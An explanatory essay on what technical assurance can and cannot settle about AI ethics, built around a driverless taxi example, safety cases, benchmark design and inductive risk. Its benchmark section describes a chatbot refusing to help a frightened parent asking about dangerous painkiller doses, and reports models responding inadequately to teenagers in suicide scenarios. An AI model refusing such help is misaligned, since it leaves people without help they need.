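# Limits of technical assurance for answering ethical questions about AI systems

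## What assurance and ethical questions are

Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. Engineers assure aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms and, more recently, systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Their work produces evidence about how a system behaves. People who ride in the system, live near it or have to license it often also want to know whether it is safe enough, whether it is fair, and whether anyone should use it at all. These are ethical questions, because any answer to them includes a value judgement, a claim that something is good, bad, acceptable or required. Technical evidence helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

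The example here is a driverless taxi service in a city. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical one, but real ones now exist. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) reports over 20 million trips in total and announces a Munich service for late 2027. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxis in September 2026, with a person still in the driver's seat (Associated Press, 2026, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*). The law requires a human in these cars because they are licensed as private hire vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver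 in the seat*, adds that Britain had opened a permit route for fully driverless taxis in May, but the new service did not use it.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A firm that wants a regulator's permission to open such a service would, in many industries, have to write an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three parts. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects the evidence to the claims, step by step, up to one top claim.

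For the taxis, the top claim might be that the service is acceptably safe to operate in the city centre at up to 30 miles an hour. Nobody can check that directly, so the firm's engineers break it up. They list the hazards (a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, a sensor that fails, a passenger who opens a door into a cycle lane) and claim, for each, that they have removed it or reduced the risk enough. They then split the claim about the pedestrian into three: the sensors detect a person at a certain distance by day, by night and in rain; the software applies the brakes whenever they do; and the brakes stop the car within that distance. The lowest claims are small enough that a single item of evidence, such as a report of braking trials or an analysis of how a camera can fail, can support each one. A reviewer can start from either end and check at each step whether the lower claims,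 if true, are enough to support the one above.

Engineers often neglect the argument. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) reports that many safety cases he had reviewed contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but barely explained how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. He points out that a firm can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. Even a well-made argument falls short of proof, and Porter and colleagues treat its reasons as defeasible, meaning that later information can overturn them.

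Arguments with hundreds of steps are hard to follow in prose. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for drawing them as diagrams. They borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people justify claims in everyday reasoning. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which users of the notation wrote for one another. GSN has six main elements, which the taxi firm might fill in as follows.

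| Element | Symbol | Possible entry for the taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The service is acceptably safe to operate in the city centre |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report of night-time braking trials |
| Context | Rounded box | Map of permitted streets, hours and weather |
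| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The engineers have found all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The regulator's guidance allows a hazard-by-hazard argument |

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would end up supporting itself. The working group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and it applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it. The top claim may be false if the taxi engineers have overlooked a hazard, even if every box under that strategy is correct.

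The group also states clearly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A diagram does let readers point to a specific part of the argument and question it. In one of the group's examples, the designers have given a machine's main protection system safety integrity level 4, a grade of how dependable it has to be, and its backup the lower level 2. A reader who sees both levels in the diagram can ask why the backup's level is lower, and the designers may then have to write a justification they had left out.

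### Where safety cases came from

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. It became a legal duty in Britain's offshore oil industry because of an accident on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by the company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed the judge Lord Cullen to lead a public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the results to Parliament on 12 November 1990.

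His statement in Hansard (1990), the official record of parliamentary debates, describes what had gone wrong. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. Cullen complained that the system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety, and that senior managers "were too easily satisfied". The main one of his 106 recommendations was that each operator should assess its own installation, present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case, and start no new installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case. He also wanted to replace most of the existing rules with regulations that set goals and let the operator decide how to meet them.

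Parliament's new rules followed in 1992. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), an operator had to demonstrate adequate systems for managing safety, and measures to reduce the risks from major accidents "to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable". From 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation without an accepted safety case. Other British industries, including defence, adopted the method, and ISO 26262, a technical standard for electronics in cars, now requires a safety case.

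Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they make anything safer. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, reported a substantial reduction in offshore risk, but it was evaluating its own regime, and the industry had also made other changes after the disaster. Of 21 companies in its management survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety; most of the rest credited Cullen's report. Twenty-five years later, Habli and colleagues still judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor, though they noted that a fair comparison is hard to run. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six industries and recounts critics' charge that safety cases can encourage a "tick-box" attitude, in which a firm writes the document to satisfy the regulator. Cullen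 had intended the case first to assure the operator itself, and only then to meet the regulator's requirements.

### Tests, benchmarks, audits and cases

News reports and company statements often blur the differences between tests, benchmarks and audits. A test is a trial of one aspect of a system. For example, engineers might roll a dummy into the road to see whether the taxi stops. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a common scoring rule, so that people can compare systems or versions. One benchmark might measure the share of pedestrians that the taxi's software finds in ten thousand stored street images. In an audit, someone checks a system, its records or the organisation around it against a list of requirements, such as whether the firm cleaned and recalibrated its sensors as often as it promised. All three are technical evaluations because a fixed method determines the score.

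An assurance case is different because it contains an argument about what the scores mean. Kelly quotes a Ministry of Defence handbook on ship safety that treats acceptance tests, audits and inspections as material for a safety case. The braking trial shows the regulator that the car stopped for a dummy. The argument has to give the firm's reasons for thinking that the dummy moved like a child, that the firm ran enough trials, and that failure to brake was the danger most worth testing, so that a reviewer can dispute them.

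The usual top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe" to operate "in a particular context", and Kelly explains both qualifications. The context is needed because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous if used in the wrong way. A taxi that copes with wide, dry streets may be dangerous in snow, so the firm has to state which streets, speeds and weather its argument covers, and the claim doesn't apply outside those conditions.

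The word "acceptably" is there because absolute safety is impossible. Some risk, called the residual risk, remains after the engineers have done everything they planned, and the case has to persuade somebody that it is small enough "when compared against some definition or notion of tolerable risk". Kelly adds that engineers rarely have to invent that definition, since industries have built up their own over time in codes and requirements. But somebody once had to choose it. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and separates risk from acceptability. People can try to measure one aspect of risk, as likelihood multiplied by severity, though he warns that the inputs are uncertain. He calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one", which depends on who faces the risk and what else is at stake. Residual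 risk becomes acceptable only when someone with the authority to decide judges it tolerable, and the level or criterion they apply is the standard.

### What people ask of a driverless taxi

A safety case for the taxi service would address one of at least six questions that residents, passengers and politicians ask about the service.

- Should the service exist at all? A city might prefer to spend its road space on buses, or to protect the livelihoods of its cab drivers. London's taxis are late for several reasons, as Kersley (2026) recounts in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*: technical hiccups, but also infighting at the transport authority and a power struggle in City Hall. Better engineering would deal with only the first.
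- Is it safe enough? The answer depends on the comparison, which might be with the average human driver, with a careful and sober one, or with the bus.
- Who bears the risk? Passengers choose the ride and get something for it. Pedestrians and cyclists share the street with the taxis whether they like it or not. Porter and colleagues ask of any such system who benefits and at what cost to others, and who carries the residual risk and for what return.
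- Whom does it serve badly? The cars may have no room for a wheelchair, the booking app may shut out people without a smartphone, and the firm may leave poorer districts off its map.
- How should it choose in an emergency? Sometimes every available manoeuvre endangers somebody, and the engineers have to settle in advance, directly or through training, what the car will tend to do. Less dramatic cases are also open. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, allows that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road in normal conditions, and asks what it will do when things get unruly.
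- Who answers for a death? A Texas lawsuit gives a foretaste, although it concerns a driver-assistance system with a person at the wheel. After a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued both the company and the driver, who says that Tesla's Autopilot system was on, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. Take the driver away and the candidates are the manufacturer, the operator, their suppliers and perhaps the regulator. Contracts may not sort this out, since their limits, as Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, do not necessarily follow the boundaries of ethical responsibility.

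The conventional safety case addresses the second question. It may also cover the others where they affect physical harm, and Porter and colleagues would go further and write assurance cases whose top claim is ethical acceptability. But problems arise even with the second question, where engineers' expertise is strongest. Suppose the taxis injure someone once every two million miles, average human drivers once every million, and careful, sober drivers once every three million. On this evidence, the taxis pass if the standard is the average driver but fail if it is the careful one. Choosing the standard is a value judgement, and there may be good reasons for the choice. But the public will probably hear only that the taxis passed. People may not realise that someone chose a standard, and so cannot contest the choice. They may also be unable to look it up, because safety cases are usually confidential,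 as Sujan and colleagues note.

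## What evidence can and cannot settle

Whether the driverless taxis pass depends on whether the regulator compares them with average or careful drivers. Assessments of other systems and other properties also depend on the standard of comparison.

- Assurance evidence describes a system and its effects.
- An ethical verdict says that something is acceptable, unacceptable or required.
- Descriptions alone do not entail such a verdict.

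If all three claims are true, assurance evidence can settle an ethical question only after somebody adds a standard. The taxis might injure someone once every two million miles, for example. To get from that description to the verdict that the city may license them, the city needs a standard that no braking trial can supply, such as "a city may license taxis that injure people less often than its average driver does". Philosophers have challenged arguments of this kind at several points, and one of their challenges requires a change to this argument.

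### From description to verdict

The claim about verdicts needs care because "acceptable" is ambiguous. An engineer who calls a risk acceptable may mean that it is below the limit in a technical standard. That is a description, and a test can establish it. A resident who asks whether the risk is acceptable wants to know whether anyone should impose it on her. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, draws a related distinction between accepted and acceptable risk. He warns that the limits people most often propose for lethal risks, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, are only levels at which people do accept such risks. Even if a survey found that every resident accepts the taxis, it would still make sense to ask whether they had understood the risk or had any other way of getting to work.

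The claim that descriptions do not entail verdicts goes back to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Logicians have found apparent exceptions. A statement of the form "A or B" is true whenever A is, so "the taxi stopped in time" entails "either the taxi stopped in time or the city ought to ban it". If that counts as an ethical conclusion, a description has entailed one. Philosophers have to word Hume's point carefully because of such cases, but the cases do not help a regulator decide anything, since any other verdict would fit just as well after the "or", including that the city ought to welcome the taxi.

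Moral naturalists have a more serious reply. They hold that moral properties are natural properties, which people can investigate by observation. On a crude version of this view, wrongness is simply the property of causing more suffering than some alternative would have caused. A complete description of the suffering would then settle whether an act was wrong. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to such views in 1903. Someone can grant that an act causes more suffering and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong, which would be odd if the two expressions meant the same thing. Many naturalists answer that they are not making a claim about meaning. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could sensibly ask whether it was, even though it had been H₂O all along.

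Even if the naturalists are right, the argument about assurance would hardly change. Braking trials and camera tests do not show that wrongness consists in causing suffering, so an engineer who relies on that idea has taken it from outside the evidence and is using it as a standard. Naturalism does imply that there is a correct standard and that people can be mistaken about it, but many philosophers who reject naturalism also accept this. The argument therefore shows that somebody has to supply a standard, but it does not show that the choice is arbitrary or a matter of taste.

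### When "safe" is already a value judgement

The most damaging objection is to the first claim, that assurance evidence is only descriptive. Calling someone cruel both describes him as a person who causes pain and does not mind, and criticises him. Philosophers call concepts like this thick. They call "good" and "right" thin because these concepts evaluate a thing but describe very little about it.

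Niklas Möller has argued that risk and safety are thick too. The *Final Report Summary* of his project, published on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, concludes that both concepts have several evaluative dimensions and that a purely descriptive analysis of either is incomplete. If so, an engineer who reports that the taxis are safe, or that a fault could cause harm, has already made a value judgement, and the evidence is not purely descriptive.

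An obvious reply is to split the concept of risk into a measurement and an evaluation, as people already do with body mass index. Someone with no views about health can divide a patient's weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres. Judging that a result above 25 is bad for his health is a separate step. If risk were like that, engineers could calculate it and leave the evaluation to others.

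The trouble is that values are needed for the calculation itself. Professional risk analysts, as Hansson explains, usually treat likelihood multiplied by severity as the whole of risk, and add up the results when several events are possible:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of each event and s is its severity. To set the severities for the taxis, someone has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Analysts often avoid this decision by counting only deaths, which in effect gives a broken leg a severity of zero.

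The formula is also open to dispute. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills fifty people with a 1 in 10 chance of an event that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so by the formula, the second risk is twice as large. Over thousands of similar decisions, choosing the smaller expected number would very probably save lives, because chance variations average out. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow this rule in a single, isolated decision. Someone who especially wants to avoid a disaster can consider the first risk greater without making an arithmetic mistake.

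Other choices come before any calculation. Suppose a man kills himself by stepping in front of a taxi. The collision may be physically identical to an accident, but a statistician may leave it out of the safety record because road safety is not about that kind of harm. Or suppose a software update reduces total injuries but makes cycling more dangerous. Some people will say the streets are now safer, and some cyclists will disagree. Another choice is how to treat ignorance. If buses and taxis have the same estimated accident rate, but the estimate for buses comes from forty years of records and the one for taxis comes from a simulator, many people would call the buses safer.

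Risk still depends partly on facts, not just on opinion. A car with worn brakes takes longer to stop, whatever anyone values. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden", rejecting both the view that physical facts alone determine it and the view that it is a social construction independent of those facts. CORDIS likewise reports that the evaluative side of risk does not threaten its objective side. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of “Objective Risk”*, accepts that people can describe every risk in several ways and that value judgements and emotions are involved, but argues against giving up the ideal of objectivity.

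The objection does refute the claim that assurance evidence only describes. If "safe" is partly a term of approval, then engineers who prove that the taxis are safe have proved something evaluative. But this doesn't show that evidence can settle ethical questions unaided, because the proof relies on someone's earlier decisions about which injuries to count and how much each should weigh. A person who disagrees with those decisions can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the measurements. Safety is also only one part of a verdict. A lifeboat crew may be right to go out in a storm even though the trip is not safe, and the city might have better uses for its roads even if the taxis are safe.

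Engineers can often describe a result in plain language that people can accept whatever their values, such as "The car stopped short of the dummy in 198 of 200 trials at night." Somebody's values explain why the firm ran that trial and why it used a child-sized dummy rather than a cat-sized one, but those values are not part of the result. Other assurance evidence already contains a standard, and people who report that evidence should also report the standard.

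### What a benchmark counts as harm

Evidence from AI safety benchmarks depends on standards for what counts as safe. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They call these benchmarks normative, in contrast to ordinary benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs a task. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the earlier GPT-2, but people may judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design a weapon.

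A benchmark's designers have to decide which outputs are harmful and how harmful each one is. Suppose a frightened parent asks a chatbot how many painkillers are dangerous for a child, and the chatbot refuses to help. That refusal gets full marks if the designers count any answer about overdoses as harmful, but it fails if they count leaving the parent without help as harmful.

Most designers give little explanation of how they made such decisions. According to Yu and colleagues, 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, which hides the difference between a mild failure and a grave one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of these, 14 give a principled justification, such as one based on earlier research, industry standards or the policies that govern use of a model. In the other 22, the levels come from the designers' own judgement or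 from another language model, or the designers give no reason.

Grading failures by severity makes the value judgement explicit but does not remove it. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took severity levels 0 to 3 from a clinical scale and, after consulting experts, gave them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one chatbot fails badly in six level 1 scenarios and another fails equally badly in one level 3 scenario. The first scores 0.6 and the second scores 1, so the second is rated more harmful. If the weights were instead equally spaced at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the first would score 2 and the second would still score 1, reversing the order. There may be good clinical reasons to prefer the first set of weights, but those reasons would not come from the chatbots' answers.

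Results also depend on whether the designers measure harm per conversation or across a population. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated that the total burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, largely because they assumed far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They present this as an illustration of possible exposure, not a count of actual harm. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the per-conversation rate, while a health ministry might want the population estimate.

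Yu and colleagues recommend that designers say whose values their judgements of harm reflect, whether those of experts, policymakers or the people affected. When demographic groups disagree about how harmful something is, they want designers to treat the disagreement as information rather than average it away as noise. The scores would be just as objective if designers followed this advice. Once the designers have fixed what counts as harm and how much, a model's score is a matter of fact, and two laboratories that run the same test with the same settings should get similar results.

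### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can state in scientific language but that science cannot answer. His first example is the biological effect of very low doses of radiation. This is a question of fact, and a scientist would know what sort of experiment to do. But as Mazur explains in *Disputes Between Experts*, the experiment would take so many mice, and so much time, staff and equipment, that probably nobody will ever run it.

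Some arithmetic shows why. Hansson imagines 1,000 people who are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five extra cases on top of the hundred that would have occurred anyway. In a group of n people with a 10% rate, the number of cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.1 × 0.9), which for 1,000 people is about 9.5. Five extra cases are therefore impossible to tell from bad luck. For the extra cases to stand out by two standard deviations, even if researchers know the normal rate exactly, n has to satisfy

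0.005n ≥ 2√(0.09n), which gives n ≥ 14,400.

The number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so if the chemical raised the rate by only a hundredth as much, researchers would need 10,000 times as many people, or 144 million. An effect is easier to detect when the disease is otherwise rare. In Hansson's other example, a chemical also harms five people in a thousand, but it gives them a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors could identify each victim.

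Undetectable effects can be large enough to worry about. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably find an effect only if it raises the normal rate of a disease by at least a tenth. For a disease that kills one person in ten, they might miss an extra risk of death of 1 in 100, which most people would consider a serious danger. The risks that people regard as a minor concern are much smaller than those science can detect. Hansson calls this difference an "ethical gap" and puts it at two to four orders of magnitude.

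Residents might ask, for example, whether thirty years of exposure to the taxis' laser sensors will make cataracts slightly more common. Cataracts are already so common that a small increase would be undetectable, so a study that found no increase would not rule one out. Scientists might have good theoretical reasons to expect little or no effect, but they could not test that expectation by counting patients.

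A letter also called *Science and Trans-Science*, in the journal *Minerva*, objects that Weinberg mixed questions that the methods of science as an institution inherently cannot answer with questions that scientists cannot answer yet because they do not know enough. Mazur mentions a third kind, questions that somebody could answer but nobody has. A regulator can order a study if nobody has done one, and she may be able to wait if the science is immature. If the question is inherently unanswerable, she will have to decide without an answer.

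Value questions differ from all of these because they would remain open even if we knew every fact. Those facts, including the result of an experiment on a billion mice, would settle the questions about radiation and cataracts. But if we learned that the lasers cause one extra cataract for every 100,000 residents, we would still have to decide whether the city may expose its residents to that risk so that others can have cheaper taxis.

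Officials can go wrong by confusing questions of fact with questions of value. They may treat a dispute about who should bear a risk as a gap in knowledge, and commission one study after another while the parties go on disagreeing. They may also put an unanswered question of fact to a vote as if it were a matter of opinion, though a vote cannot change how radiation affects people. A decision that cannot wait for the facts involves both kinds of question, because someone has to judge which mistake would be worse. This is the problem of inductive risk. Weinberg concluded that scientists need to play a different role in policy when a question is trans-scientific than when they can answer it.

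### What evidence does settle

Evidence still settles a great deal, because most ethical arguments about technology depend on facts, and an argument with a false premise fails even if the values behind it are admirable. A councillor might say that the city should license the taxis because they will let disabled people travel alone. If trials show that wheelchair users cannot get into the cars, that argument fails, although she may find another. Tests can also check opponents' claim that the cars cannot detect people in dark clothes at night.

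Evidence about what is feasible can also end an ethical argument, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Many writers have asked how a driverless car should choose in such a case. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that the puzzle is an unhelpful guide to design. Engineers try to avoid such situations by making cars predict trouble and drive conservatively, and nobody could list in advance all the small details that might affect what a car should do. The paper also describes how a car's software might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then a 26% probability in the next, almost identical frame, with a 67% probability of being a road sign. A rule to spare the younger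 of two people would be useless in such a car. Findings like this can go out of date as engineers improve the software. "Not feasible" can also mean only "too expensive", which is a value judgement.

Evidence also settles whether a system meets a standard, provided that the standard is precise enough to test. The finding is conditional on that standard. For example, engineers can establish and defend the finding that the taxis meet a standard of injuring people less often than the average driver does. Someone who thinks this standard is far too lax can accept the finding without contradicting themselves.

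Engineers can test a system against several standards and report a conditional result for each. Sometimes the results all agree, and the regulator does not have to decide which standard is right. In the earlier example, average drivers injured someone once every million miles and careful drivers once every three million. Taxis that injured someone once every half a million miles would fail both standards, and taxis that did so once every four million miles would pass both.

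As a second example, suppose the taxi firm is considering two new software versions that cost the same as the current one. The figures are injuries per ten million miles.

| Software | Passengers | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Version A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Version B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Version A causes 2, 3 and 3 injuries in the three groups, while the current version causes 3, 4 and 3. Someone who wants the fewest injuries overall will prefer A. So will someone who cares most about the group with the most injuries, because that number falls from 4 to 3. Someone who objects to any change that makes a group worse off has no reason to object to A. Version A also has the lower weighted total for any positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, because 2w₁ + 3w₂ + 3w₃ is always less than 3w₁ + 4w₂ + 3w₃. The same reasoning applies to kinds of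 injury. If one system causes fewer deaths, fewer broken legs and fewer bruises than another, nobody needs to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

The three standards do not all favour the same option between A and B. B has the lower total, but it injures five cyclists compared with A's three, so the other two standards favour A. More precise figures would not resolve this difference.

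Hansson describes a starker case, in which gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one person there can repair the leak. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If she releases the gas outside, he will be in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 neighbours will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson accepts that sending him in is a fairly reliable way to minimise deaths, but argues that a rational manager could still refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The manager would still face this choice even if she knew every probability exactly.

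Agreement across standards also depends on a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which standards are plausible. A resident who believes that no machine should endanger a person will reject version A along with the rest. The agreement also covers only the options being compared. All three standards favour A over the current software, but this does not show that the city should have driverless taxis rather than more buses. A result that holds under many different standards is still worth looking for, because people can accept it for different reasons and argue only about the cases where the choice of standard makes a difference.

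### Who is responsible for an accident

Suppose one of the taxis kills a cyclist. Investigators can find out what the sensors recorded, which software was running, who approved it and what earlier trials had shown. They will know a good deal about what caused the death, but they may not know whom to blame. Burton and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if they helped cause it, had relevant control over what happened, and had relevant knowledge of it and its likely consequences. Machine learning reduces both control and knowledge, because engineers cannot specify everything a car should do on a busy street and often cannot explain afterwards why it did what it did. Burton and colleagues call the result a responsibility gap, in which many people have contributed to a harm but perhaps none of them deserves blame for it.

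Emails and test records are evidence about both conditions, since they can show what an engineer knew and what she could change. But how much control counts as "relevant" is a question about the standard, and so is whether her ignorance was negligent. Burton and colleagues say negligent ignorance is no excuse. "Negligent" is a thick concept, because it implies that the engineer ought to have known. Two investigators might agree on everything in the log and still disagree about whether she should have spent another month on simulations.

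The law can settle who pays for an injury without settling who is morally to blame. In English law, as Burton and colleagues describe it, an employer usually has to compensate the victims when an employee injures someone through negligent driving at work. If software does the driving, victims lose that route, because software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. Parliament could close the gap by making operators pay whether or not they were at fault, but that would not settle who is morally to blame.

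Burton and colleagues suggest that design teams should decide in advance what the car ought to do in borderline situations, such as when it must cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Team members would compare their judgements with their principles and revise both until they fit together. This would not cover everything that happens after the design is finished, but a team that made such a decision knowingly would have more control over its results, and responsibility depends partly on that control.

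### Whether anyone has the right to deploy the system

Even if the taxis never injured anybody, a resident could still ask what gives a private company the right to run them on her street. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They count bias and loss of privacy as harms, as well as catastrophes, but say that questions about power and legitimacy still do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. They add that transparency may be valuable in itself, even where it prevents no harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

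Evidence can establish whether the company has a licence, whether officials consulted the residents and how many of them objected. If the mayor claims that the public supports the service, a poll can prove him wrong. These facts are fairly easy to collect, but they don't determine whether a majority may impose the taxis on a minority, or whether a legal licence is enough. Nearly all of the difficulty is in answering those questions. Someone could treat them as safety questions by counting it as a harm when people have no say over their own streets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat work on the private concentration of power as part of AI safety. But whether concentrated power has harmful effects, such as higher fares, is a different question from whether anyone was entitled to that power. A definition of harm that covers both contains a theory of legitimacy, and people will disagree about that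 theory.

### Whether an AI system's own welfare counts

The facts about AI welfare are as uncertain as the values. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety does not say whose harm counts, so it would include research on AI welfare if AI systems can be harmed. A developer can offer a chatbot a choice of tasks and record which ones it avoids, or let it end conversations and count how often it does. These are ordinary technical evaluations, but it is much less clear what the results would show about welfare. A model trained on human writing may produce the words of a distressed person whether or not it feels anything, and its developer could train it to produce cheerful ones instead. Researchers can also study the computations inside the model, but they would need a theory of which computations amount to feeling, and they have not agreed on one. In the terms of the letter to *Minerva*,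 it is not clear whether the question is inherently unanswerable or only unanswerable for now.

Suppose someone established that the model can suffer. Nearly every plausible ethical standard condemns causing suffering for no reason, so the standards would agree that a developer should prevent it where prevention costs nothing. They would differ on what the developer should do if prevention were expensive, and on whether a thousand copies of a model count a thousand times as much as one. Some disagreement would remain even if the model turned out to feel nothing, because some philosophers think that having goals or preferences is enough for a being to matter morally.

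Developers have to decide how to treat their models before any of these questions are resolved. Hansson argues, about risks in general, that ignoring all early signs of danger short of full scientific proof would be hard to defend. A developer who agrees might take precautions now that require few resources. Tests could then show whether she had carried them out, but not whether the model was any better off.

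## How much evidence is enough

Even when a city has chosen a safety standard for its driverless taxis, someone has to decide when the evidence shows that the taxis meet it. Suppose the standard is that a taxi must fail to stop in time for fewer than one in every 1,000 pedestrians who step into the road. The firm runs 1,000 braking trials and the taxi stops in time in all of them. That is encouraging, but a taxi that fails once in 1,000 on average, and so falls short of the standard, would have a 37% chance of the same result. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a tester can call the evidence sufficient without making a value judgement.

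### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that she cannot:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
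5. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement.

He compares a drug with a batch of belt buckles. Before we accept that the drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, we want to be highly confident, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a machine has stamped the buckles properly.

Rudner argued that even a scientist with no prejudices would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Other writers had already pointed out that values affect which problems scientists study, and that scientists have prejudices like anyone else. Their opponents could reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps her prejudices out of her work. Rudner thought these replies had some force, but they don't apply to his own argument.

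The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, as Douglas (2000) recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. A tester can wrongly approve an unsafe system or wrongly refuse a safe one. With a fixed amount of evidence, she can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

### How many trials a claim needs

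Statisticians can work out what a run of trials without a failure shows. Let δ be the failure rate that the regulator will not tolerate. If the taxi's true rate is δ, it passes one trial with probability 1 − δ, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. A worse taxi is even less likely to manage it. The tester chooses an error probability α, the highest chance she will accept of passing a taxi that fails at rate δ or worse. She then needs

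(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ).

The table gives the smallest number of trials, all without a failure, for several choices.

| Failure rate to rule out (δ) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

The table's entries follow from mathematics, but the tester has to choose which row and column to use. For a limit of one in 1,000, going from α = 0.05 to α = 0.01 requires another 1,608 trials. Whether that is worth the money and the delay depends on what happens if a bad taxi passes the test, which is Rudner's fourth premise. Many researchers use 0.05 out of habit. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook of his day, which listed the customary levels and added that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

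A smaller α also makes a safe system more likely to fail the test. A taxi that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the regulator allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, and a 10% chance of completing 4,603. The tester could allow one failure, but she would then need about 4,740 trials for α = 0.05. She has to choose that plan before she starts. If she plans 2,995 trials and extends the test whenever the taxi fails once, an unsafe taxi can pass either the original test or the extended one, so its overall probability of passing rises above 5%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives similar advice for tests of what AI systems can do: experts should agree on the thresholds while they design the test, not debate them once results are coming in.

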